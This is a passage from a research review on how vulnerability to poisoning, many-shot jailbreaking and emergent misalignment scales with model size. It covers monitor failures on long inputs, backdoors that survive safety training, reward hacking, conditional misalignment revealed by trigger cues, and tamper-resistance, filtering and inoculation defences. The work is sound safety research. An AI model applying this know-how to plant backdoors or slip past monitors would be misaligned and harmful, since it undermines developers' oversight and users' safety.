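Developers can limit the context window, but users want long ones. Changing or screening the prompt looks more promising. In one test with 205 examples in the prompt, Anil and colleagues cut the attack success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2% by adding warnings before and after the user's text. Adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful.

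Separate monitoring models also miss more harmful text as the input gets longer. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless text and tested 15 open monitors, counting strict and loose settings separately. The share of harmful passages caught fell by 50 percentage points on average as the text grew from about 250 words to 32,000. Most of the loss came from dilution, since detection fell by only 18 points when the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful passage instead.

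Almost all of a many-shot prompt is harmful, so dilution should be less of a problem. Six monitors caught 74% of such prompts on average. One caught only 11%, mainly because the examples disrupted its output so much that it rarely gave a valid verdict. Chen and colleagues then had the monitors check long prompts in short pieces and flag the whole prompt if any piece looked harmful. All six caught every many-shot prompt this way, but they had to process more tokens. That test contained only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many innocent prompts the method would block. In tests with both harmful and innocent text, however, a score that also penalises false alarms improved on average.

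Cheap computation seems likely to help defenders monitor for many-shot jailbreaking more than longer context windows help attackers carry it out. The same may not be true of emergent misalignment.

Two examples of bad financial advice were enough to affect Gemini, and a filter built to catch dangerous requests might not flag either one. Attack prompts can also be shorter for models that learn faster from examples, which gives a monitor less to detect.

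### Why prompts and weight changes can give different results

The same kind of bad advice can have very different effects in a prompt and in training data. Liu and colleagues found that eight examples of risky financial advice in a prompt produced no misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but Rao and colleagues made the same model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. The amount of bad advice differed greatly between the two experiments, so they don't show that prompts are inherently weaker. However, a developer who tested only prompts would have reached the wrong conclusion about fine-tuning.

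Fine-tuning can gradually remove safety training, whereas a prompt leaves it in place and works against it. We therefore can't infer from the many-shot exponent how many fine-tuning examples a model can withstand. Larger models may learn more from each example in both settings, which would give the two size trends a common cause. Testing this would require measuring both trends in the same model family.

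Defences against harmful prompts and altered weights also differ. A monitor can block a suspicious prompt, and the prompt's effect is temporary unless the system saves it in lasting memory. But altered weights affect every later conversation, including those with innocent prompts.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined attempts to prevent or remove emergent misalignment from fine-tuning, such as mixing in harmless data or fine-tuning on it afterwards. The treated models could look aligned on standard questions but still misbehave when a question contained cues from the original training.

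## Statistical theory: how far the trends can be extended

A forecast about the next frontier model requires extending most of these trends well beyond the tested sizes, and the result depends heavily on the extrapolation method.

### Published predictions

Wan and colleagues claimed in 2023 that larger models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues turned this claim into a forecast that vulnerability will probably increase with scale, and that future models are likely to be vulnerable even when the poisoned share of the data is well below 0.5%, the lowest they tested. The project's original hypothesis, proposed by team member Kellin Pelrine, was that larger models would be more vulnerable, so the team did not invent it to fit the results. They also expect backdoors to become easier to plant and harder to remove, although the trend with model size was not significant for the code backdoor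 they tested.

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their small agents, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. This is a modest prediction, since it would still be correct if vulnerability stopped rising at 4 billion parameters. They say the most consequential open question is whether a backdoor's persistence follows any known scaling law.

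These predictions are hard to prove wrong because none is tied to a specific model, dose or date. Canale (October 2026) declines to say whether frontier models are becoming easier or harder to keep safe. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort of keeping a model safe grows with its size, and most related comparisons covered only two to five sizes.

### The effort needed to hold a safety target

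Canale's framework begins with a safety target for one risk, such as giving false answers to no more than 10% of a set of questions. The burden is the amount of some resource, such as training examples or computation, that a particular method needs to bring a model to that target. Canale assumes that it follows a power law:

*B*(*N*) = *a* · *N*^*k*

Here *N* is the model's size, *a* sets the level of the burden and *k* sets how fast it grows. Each risk has its own *a* and *k*, and a better training method can change both.

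Suppose the developer's safety budget grows in proportion to *N*. The share of the budget that one risk uses is then:

*B*(*N*)/*N* = *a* · *N*^(*k* − 1)

If *k* is below 1, this share shrinks as models grow, and Canale says scaling helps. If *k* is 1, safety work keeps pace. If *k* is above 1, the share grows without limit, which Canale calls alignment debt. Making a model ten times as large cuts the share to about a third when *k* is 0.5 and roughly triples it when *k* is 1.5.

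The threshold is 1 only for this kind of budget. If the budget grows as *N*^β, the threshold is β. Under Chinchilla scaling, training computation grows roughly as *N*², so a developer that always used 1% of it for safety could keep up at any *k* below 2. With a fixed safety budget, the developer would fall behind at any *k* above 0.

### Why small models can give a false trend

A developer has to correct many risks at once. If their burdens simply add up, the total is a sum of power laws, and the risk with the largest *k* eventually dominates it even if it was negligible in small models. Here is an invented example with one common failure (*k* = 0.5) and one rare failure (*k* = 1.5):

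| Model size (smallest = 1) | Burden of common failure | Burden of rare failure | Total | Exponent since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 313 | 32 | 345 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 3,130 | 31,620 | 34,750 | 1.24 |

Someone who tested only the two smallest models would measure an exponent of 0.54 and conclude that scaling helps. Extending that line to the largest model gives a burden of about 4,100, but the true figure is more than eight times that. Canale proves that extrapolating from smaller models in this way underestimates any sum of power laws whose exponents differ. At each size, the exponent of the total is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each risk's share of the burden, so it rises with *N* as the fast-growing risks gain weight. The error is worse if testers also miss the fastest-growing failures.

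A similar argument applies to attackers, but with a minimum in place of the sum, because an attacker needs only the working method that takes the least effort. If the effort each method takes follows its own power law in model size, the method whose effort falls fastest will eventually take the least, even if it took more than other methods on small models. A line fitted to small models would then overestimate the effort needed to misalign large ones.

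Saturation can reverse the bias. An attack success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a curve that rises steeply among small models must flatten later, and a power law fitted to the steep part will overestimate the rate in larger models. It will also overestimate a failure that larger models stop making. Canale therefore recommends reporting the exponent between each pair of neighbouring sizes alongside the overall fit. A finding that scaling helps may not last if those exponents are rising, and a finding of alignment debt may not last if they are falling.

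### Measurements up to 72 billion parameters

Canale applied the framework twice, each time preregistering the analysis by publishing the method and decision rule before looking at the outcome. The earlier study used public data from Howe and colleagues' adversarial training experiments on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% on a spam-detection task grew as *N*^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

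However, the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which probably made the small ones seem to need more compute to protect than they did. The exponent also depends on the training method. When the training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target against the stronger one, so there was no exponent to measure.

For the later study, Canale trained LoRA add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. Canale defined the burden as the amount of training needed to reach the target and still meet it at the next check, without losing more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. The targets were at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky answers to questions on topics such as seeking power, and at most 55% agreement with a view the user had just stated. In a separate test,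 Canale planted a backdoor in five instruction-tuned versions with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which made the models write a hostile phrase after a trigger. The target was to cut this response to 10% of triggered prompts.

The table gives *k* for computation. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once. Canale counted scaling as helping with a risk only when the whole interval for that risk was below 0.9.

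| Risk | *k* | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not measurable | – | Undetermined |

The two favourable conclusions hold better across the full range of model sizes than for the largest models. When Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters, *k* rose to 0.18 for false answers and 0.71 for risky dispositions. Curved fits put the exponents at 72 billion parameters near 1.15 and 0.99, though the first could be anywhere from 0.04 to 2.34. This pattern, which a sum of power laws would produce, means that the effort of correcting still larger models might grow as fast as the models themselves.

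The result for false answers also depends heavily on the models' starting rates. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had little to correct. When the target was to halve each model's starting rate, *k* rose from 0.09 (measured the same way) to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.00. Both favourable verdicts held in a preregistered repeat on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the one for risky dispositions depended on the smallest model, without which *k* was 0.85.

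The results for agreement with the user show that a single run can badly mislead a forecast. The one planned run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the 32-billion-parameter model, giving an exponent of 4.1 between those two sizes. Two further runs reached the target after only 128 to 256 examples, in line with the smaller models, and *k* for the whole range fell to 0.83. A forecaster who had extended the original jump would have predicted a huge increase in the number of examples needed because of one unlucky seed.

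A defender who knew the trigger needed only 128 to 256 examples to remove the backdoor at every model size. When the defender didn't know the trigger, 4,096 examples of ordinary safety training removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model. It survived in the two smaller and two larger models, so the result gives little support to the idea that size itself makes backdoors harder to remove. The test was also artificial, because the backdoor was in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit.

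### The defender's effort and the attacker's cost

The forecast is about the attacker's effort, but all these exponents describe the defender's, and one does not determine the other. Measured in examples instead of computation, the effort needed to correct false answers fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size, and the effort needed to correct risky dispositions fell roughly in inverse proportion to its square root. If larger models learn more from each example, it may take fewer examples both to correct them and to corrupt them. Canale's favourable results are therefore compatible with the trend that Bowen and colleagues found.

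Measuring the effort needed to misalign or correct a model would not show how often it misbehaves before any intervention. Agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest, yet the largest was no harder to correct than most of the others.

Canale's burden also does not include the work of finding failures. In models with at least 3 billion parameters, evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time. The backdoor results suggest that finding the problem can matter more than fixing it, since the defender has to search for a trigger that the attacker has hidden.

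### A worked extrapolation from three model sizes

The agent experiment by Hu and colleagues is a good test of how much we can learn from three sizes. The calculation below is only an illustration and is not meant as a forecast. It uses the average success rates for the rare-string trigger, with 32 tries per prompt.

A straight line fitted to the percentages would eventually pass 100%, so the usual approach is to convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0.

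| Parameters (billions) | Success rate | ln(size) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.1% | −0.51 | −3.84 |
| 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.53 | −3.18 |
| 4 | 10.5% | 1.39 | −2.14 |

The best-fitting line is:

log-odds = −3.47 + 0.89 · ln(size in billions)

The log-odds are zero when ln(size) = 3.47/0.886 = 3.91, which is a size of about 50 billion parameters. This result looks useful because many current models are larger.

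The slope is uncertain because the line is fitted to only three data points. Estimating the line's slope and height leaves one degree of freedom for measuring how far the points scatter around it. The scatter has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the slope's standard error is 0.163. With one degree of freedom, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side, or 2.07, so the slope could be anywhere from about −1.2 to 3.0. A negative slope would mean that larger models are less vulnerable, and the success rate would not reach 50% at any larger size.

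The interval is this wide mainly because there are so few sizes. The rise was much steeper with the ordinary-text trigger, but the same method gives a slope of 2.3 with an interval from −1.3 to 5.9. The separate training runs contain more information than the averages do. For the rare string, the published mean and range are enough to work out all three results at each size. A line through all nine runs has a slope of about 1.3, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.0, and reaches 50% near 29 billion parameters. (One run had no successes, which has no log-odds, so this calculation counts it as half a success in 1,000 prompts.)

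The choice of curve matters even more. All three curves below rise across the tested sizes, but they disagree enormously about what comes next:

| What rises in a straight line with ln(size) | Size at which success reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the success rate (a power law) | 28 billion |
| Log-odds of success | 50 billion |
| Success rate itself | 46 trillion |

The extrapolation also assumes much less training data than a real model of that size would have. Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, which would be only two tokens per parameter for a model with 50 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training data would be ten times as large, and so would the amount of poison if its share stayed at 0.1%.

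### What more model sizes would buy

Canale gives a formula for the precision of a slope. If σ is the scatter around the line, five sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range give a 95% interval of ±0.87σ, and seven give ±0.63σ. The three sizes used by Hu and colleagues cover less than a sevenfold range and give ±9.5σ. With the same scatter, the five-size design would narrow that interval about elevenfold. Roughly a factor of four comes from having three degrees of freedom instead of one, and the rest from the wider range.

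The scatter would probably be larger than 0.22. The nine separate runs have a scatter of about 1.7, so averages of three runs should have a scatter of about 1. The three published averages are closer to a line than this, probably by luck. With a scatter of 1, five sizes with three runs each would give an interval of about ±0.9 for the slope, barely narrow enough to distinguish a slope of 0.89 from zero. Seven sizes with five runs each would give about ±0.5.

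That would take 35 pretraining runs, some of them expensive. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter agent took 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips, or 72 chip-days. A 60-billion-parameter model would need about 1,100 chip-days to train on the same amount of text, and about 13,000 to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Few academic groups could afford many such runs, but a cluster of 20,000 chips could complete a 13,000-chip-day run in less than a day. Frontier developers could settle much of this question for a small fraction of what they spend on one new model.

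### How damage changes with the poisoned share

Extrapolating to frontier models also means extrapolating to much smaller shares of poisoned data. In September 2026, Halder and colleagues published a study of how the damage depends on that share. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or unexpected switches into French, and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and fitted it to the poisoned share ε:

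Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

In a simple theory, *a* would be 2. If a clean model is at a smooth minimum of its error, a little poison moves it a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance. But the fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the stage of training. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because models learn a good deal from rare kinds of text, where a few poisoned examples can outweigh the clean ones.

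They worked out the consequences exactly in a simplified model, where a number *q* describes how rare the informative examples are (a lower *q* means that more depends on rare ones). The exponent *a* is *q*/(*q* + 2) when data is limited relative to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/*q* when data is plentiful. With *q* = 2, these are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 would then reduce the damage 100-fold when data is limited and 10,000-fold when it is plentiful, so an exponent measured in one setting could give a very poor forecast for the other.

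When Halder and colleagues compared models that had each received the amount of training an older scaling rule recommends for their size, both *C* and *a* rose with model size. A higher *C* increases the damage, but a higher *a* reduces it at low doses, because raising a small fraction to a higher power makes it smaller. In an invented example, a small model has *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.8, and a large one has *C* = 4 and *a* = 1.2. Their curves cross where ε^0.4 = 1/4, at a share of about 3%. The large model suffers more damage above that share and less below it. A comparison at high doses could therefore give the wrong ranking for the doses that a real attacker can manage.

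This study does not show how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor, because it measures lost quality on clean text, and a successful backdoor may not reduce that quality. Halder and colleagues also used larger poisoned shares than most studies of attacks, and they warn that their law may not hold for arbitrarily small shares.

### Parameters, computation and release dates

The same data can give different forecasts depending on whether the success rate is plotted against parameters or training computation. A model with 40 billion parameters would be ten times the size of the largest agent of Hu and colleagues, and if it were also trained on ten times as much text, it would use about 100 times as much computation. The fitted line for the rare-string trigger gives a success rate of about 45% if the trend follows parameters, but about 86% if it follows computation. The experiment cannot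 show which is right, because every agent was trained on the same amount of text, so parameters and computation rose together.

The choice between total and active parameters (those used for each token) also matters because, as Canale notes, most recent frontier open models are mixtures of experts. On the same line, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1 would have a success rate of about 43% measured by active parameters and 91% measured by total parameters. Canale suggests also plotting results against training computation and a capability score, which would allow comparisons between these models and ordinary ones. A capability score would also reflect improvements from post-training.

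A forecast about the next frontier model uses yet another axis, the release date. The yearly change in susceptibility can be split into two parts:

yearly change = (effect of size × yearly growth in ln(size)) + effect of everything else that changed

Size experiments estimate only the effect of size. The growth term can be negative, as it probably was from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the last term can outweigh the effect of size, as the results for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 suggest. Successive releases can therefore become harder to misalign even if larger models are easier to misalign, other things being equal.

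Emergent misalignment may also have a threshold above 200 billion parameters, which would make the trends harder to extend. The threshold cannot be detected from a line fitted only to models below it, and a line fitted to models on both sides would wrongly predict further similar increases.

### Forecast questions that can be scored

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability for an event that will clearly either happen or not. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Each question below covers the first qualifying experiment published by 31 December 2027, and is void if there is none.

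1. **Will 100 poisoned documents be enough for a larger model?** The experiment must train a model with at least 30 billion parameters from scratch, on at least 20 tokens per parameter, using the gibberish backdoor and document length of Souly and colleagues. The answer is yes if perplexity after the trigger rises by more than 50 in at least two of three runs. In the original experiment, 100 documents failed at every size up to 13 billion parameters, so a yes would be good evidence that the number needed falls as models grow.

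2. **Will the agent backdoor keep getting stronger?** The experiment must repeat the rare-string attack of Hu and colleagues on a model with 12 billion to 16 billion parameters, with the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% poison and post-training. The answer is yes if the average success rate in 32 tries, over at least three runs, is above 20%. At 14 billion parameters, the power law predicts 28%, the log-odds line 24% and the straight line 15%. Given how much the runs varied, a probability much above 60% would be hard to justify.

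3. **Are newer releases cheaper to misalign?** The experiment must compare at least ten pairs of consecutive open-weight releases from the same model families, with parameter counts within 25% of each other and every newer model released after 2025. It must fine-tune both models in each pair on the same harmful examples, at five or more doses, and find the smallest dose that produces harmful answers to half of a fixed set of dangerous requests. The answer is yes if the newer model needs a smaller dose in at least 70% of the pairs, with ties counting as no. If each of ten pairs were a coin toss, this would happen about 17% of the time.

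## Tests of defences and other changes that could break the trend

A size trend will continue only if developers keep building models in much the same way. The Gemma 2 exception and the low scores of the newest Gemma and Qwen models suggest that training choices can outweigh size, but nobody has established which ones were responsible. Researchers have tested four changes: training a model to withstand later tampering, removing dangerous material from its pretraining data, adding material about well-behaved AI, and changing the prompts or the mixture of examples used in fine-tuning.

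### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights. In the most direct version, the developer rehearses the attack before release:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy briefly on harmful examples.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful.
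4. Repeat, while also training the original on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the quantity to minimise as:

loss(*θ*) = alignment loss(*θ*) + *λ* · *R*(*θ*′)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *θ*′ for the weights after the simulated attack, and *λ* for the importance given to that simulation. *R* is a penalty on whatever the defender wants to avoid in the attacked copy. It usually penalises harmful answers, but it can instead penalise usefulness, so that an attacker ends up with a broken model. The defence Booster simulates one step of harmful training, and TAR simulates several. Other defences don't simulate an attack, but train the model to keep refusing while small disturbances alter its weights or internal activity.

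TamperBench (Hossain et al.) tested attacks on five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The TAR defence gave the most protection, cutting worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR version scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format account for 0.08 of that 0.27 loss, and wrong answers account for the rest. Specific, convincing answers also score higher on the harmfulness scale, so some of the drop in harmfulness may reflect a less competent model rather than a more resistant one.

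The group also applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion parameters. Two lowered MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1 on the Llama models, yet malicious attacks still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

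Some defences did much better against a small attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. These defences can therefore mean that it takes a larger attack to misalign a model, but an attacker who controls the amount of training and harmful data can make the attack larger.

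Zloczower and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker keep training. They applied six defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

A defence fails easily by that standard, because a rise of 0.022 counts the same as one of 0.520. Comparing defended and undefended models under the same attack is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model, so the defences didn't delay the rise much either.

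The one combination that held was a defence called VAA on Zephyr-7B. It kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. VAA failed differently on Qwen3 8B. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363, but capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which would leave the attacker with a much less useful model.

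Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not include TAR. Still, their explanation for the erosion is convincing. A defence protects the model near its released weights, or along the short attack that the developer rehearsed, and an attacker with the weights can train until the model leaves that region. The developer can rehearse longer attacks before release, but the attacker can then train for longer than the developer rehearsed.

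### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can't explain it, even after losing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stronger version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the later, higher-quality phase of training, a weaker version passed flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

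The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially less knowledgeable than the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

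This is strong evidence that missing knowledge is hard to restore, but it is not evidence about whether good behaviour is hard to change. The models had no chat training, so they had no trained refusals to remove. The tests measured answers to questions about biology, chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model could still learn to deceive its users, favour a company or respond to a backdoor trigger as easily as an unfiltered one.

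Filtering mainly reduces the harm that follows a successful attack. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy by its compliance. Filtering lowers the accuracy, while safety training lowers the compliance. However, an attacker can supply the missing facts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

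In a later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering out material on whole scientific or engineering domains can produce lasting safeguards, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not seem to. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, though differences in how developers filter make such results hard to compare.

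The review leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They might, because a filter that misses 1% of dangerous documents leaves ten times as many in a dataset ten times as large. If the number of dangerous documents matters more than their share of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, a filter that works for a small model could fail for a large one. Nobody appears to have tested the same filter across a wide range of model sizes.

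### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

Alignment pretraining tries to change a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might reproduce that behaviour when a prompt tells it to act as an AI. Adding text about AI systems that behave well to the pretraining data could make good behaviour more likely.

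Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. They left one dataset unchanged and removed most discussion of AI from another. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the other two. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one dataset and misbehaving in the other. The table shows how often each model, before post-training, chose the misaligned action when given two options.

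| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most persuasive result, because the researchers had written no documents for those situations. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to the 50% that choosing at random between two actions would give, so they are less alarming than they look. Adding documents about misbehaving AI changed the model's behaviour only slightly, and not at all in the other situations.

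The benefit persisted after ordinary post-training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included many safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with unchanged data. Oddly, the model pretrained on text about misbehaving AI was also less misaligned than the one with unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining on bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target that behaviour.

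Most of the benefit came from adding the documents in the last 10% of base training, so a developer would not have to train a new model from scratch. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

Good behaviour is much harder to preserve under harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues tried narrow fine-tuning, even the models that were best behaved at the start became broadly misaligned. Pretraining can evidently improve a model's behaviour in ways that last through ordinary post-training, but there is no good evidence yet that it raises the number of harmful examples needed to misalign the model.

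### Asking for bad behaviour during fine-tuning

A developer who can't avoid training on flawed data can try to limit what the model learns from it. One option is to stop training early. Another is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds instructions to the training examples asking for the bad behaviour. If the examples include code that cheats its tests, the instruction asks for code that cheats. The model can then fit the examples by following the instruction, without becoming more inclined to cheat when nobody asks. The developer removes the instruction after training.

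Developers can't always delete the bad examples. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything*, a developer wants a model to answer in French, but every available French answer is in capital letters. Filtering out the answers in capitals would also remove all the French.

The first tests of inoculation were encouraging. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced unwanted behaviour in four fine-tuning settings with little loss of the intended skills. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a single instruction telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on three narrow datasets.

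However, those tests mostly measured how the model behaved without the instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues also tested prompts that resembled the training data. They applied this check to inoculation and to two simpler treatments: mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards.

Mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data hid the misalignment almost completely from ordinary tests. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code. The first three rows show models whose training data also contained these conversations. In the last row, every request in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

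| Training data and test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% insecure code, ordinary questions | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% insecure code, answers requested as Python text | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, answers requested as Python text | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code for teaching, questions with a teaching context | 0.3% | 7.1% |

The questions had nothing to do with programming, but asking for the answer in a Python template brought the misalignment back. Some of it remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

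Later training on harmless data worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is about ten times the rate for ordinary questions but far below the rates for mixing.

Inoculation left stronger triggers for the behaviour it was meant to suppress. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a distinctive formatting instruction was present. Inoculation cut this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%. In some runs, the model called itself Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the training instruction.

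Training a model on its own outputs offers some protection. This is relevant to reinforcement learning, which usually trains models that way and in which Anthropic has used inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. Under that same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the false answers, and about 22% if another model had. Prompts that only resembled the original had no effect when GPT-4.1 had written the answers. In a second test, training on the model's own outputs substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

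Inoculation is still useful if the alternative is a model that misbehaves in every conversation. But a developer who tests only ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour is gone when other prompts can still trigger it.

### Clean data can make poison more effective

Mixing clean data into poisoned data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Matt Clarke, Jan Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits the stated grading criterion instead of doing the task properly. These examples used an inoculation prompt saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary assistant prompt.

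Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, little more than the original model's 4.3%. When only 20% (194 examples) were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

These figures are averages of three runs, each measured at its worst point in training, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A simpler experiment shows the same effect more strongly. A version of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. Fine-tuning the original model on these lists never made it answer in German. Adding 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction made it answer in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps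 had no such effect.

The proposed explanation is that the model could link the unusual behaviour to either the task (continuing a list) or the trigger (the name Michael), because the two always occur together in the poisoned data. Training favours the link that requires the smallest change to the model. The task is much more prominent than a name, so the model links the behaviour to the task, and the behaviour doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, which rules out the task and leaves the trigger.

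Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, none of which shows the behaviour. Because the task is the more prominent feature, *a* is much smaller than *c*. The number *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for the same task. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives:

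| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity (*q*) | Behaviour with trigger (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |

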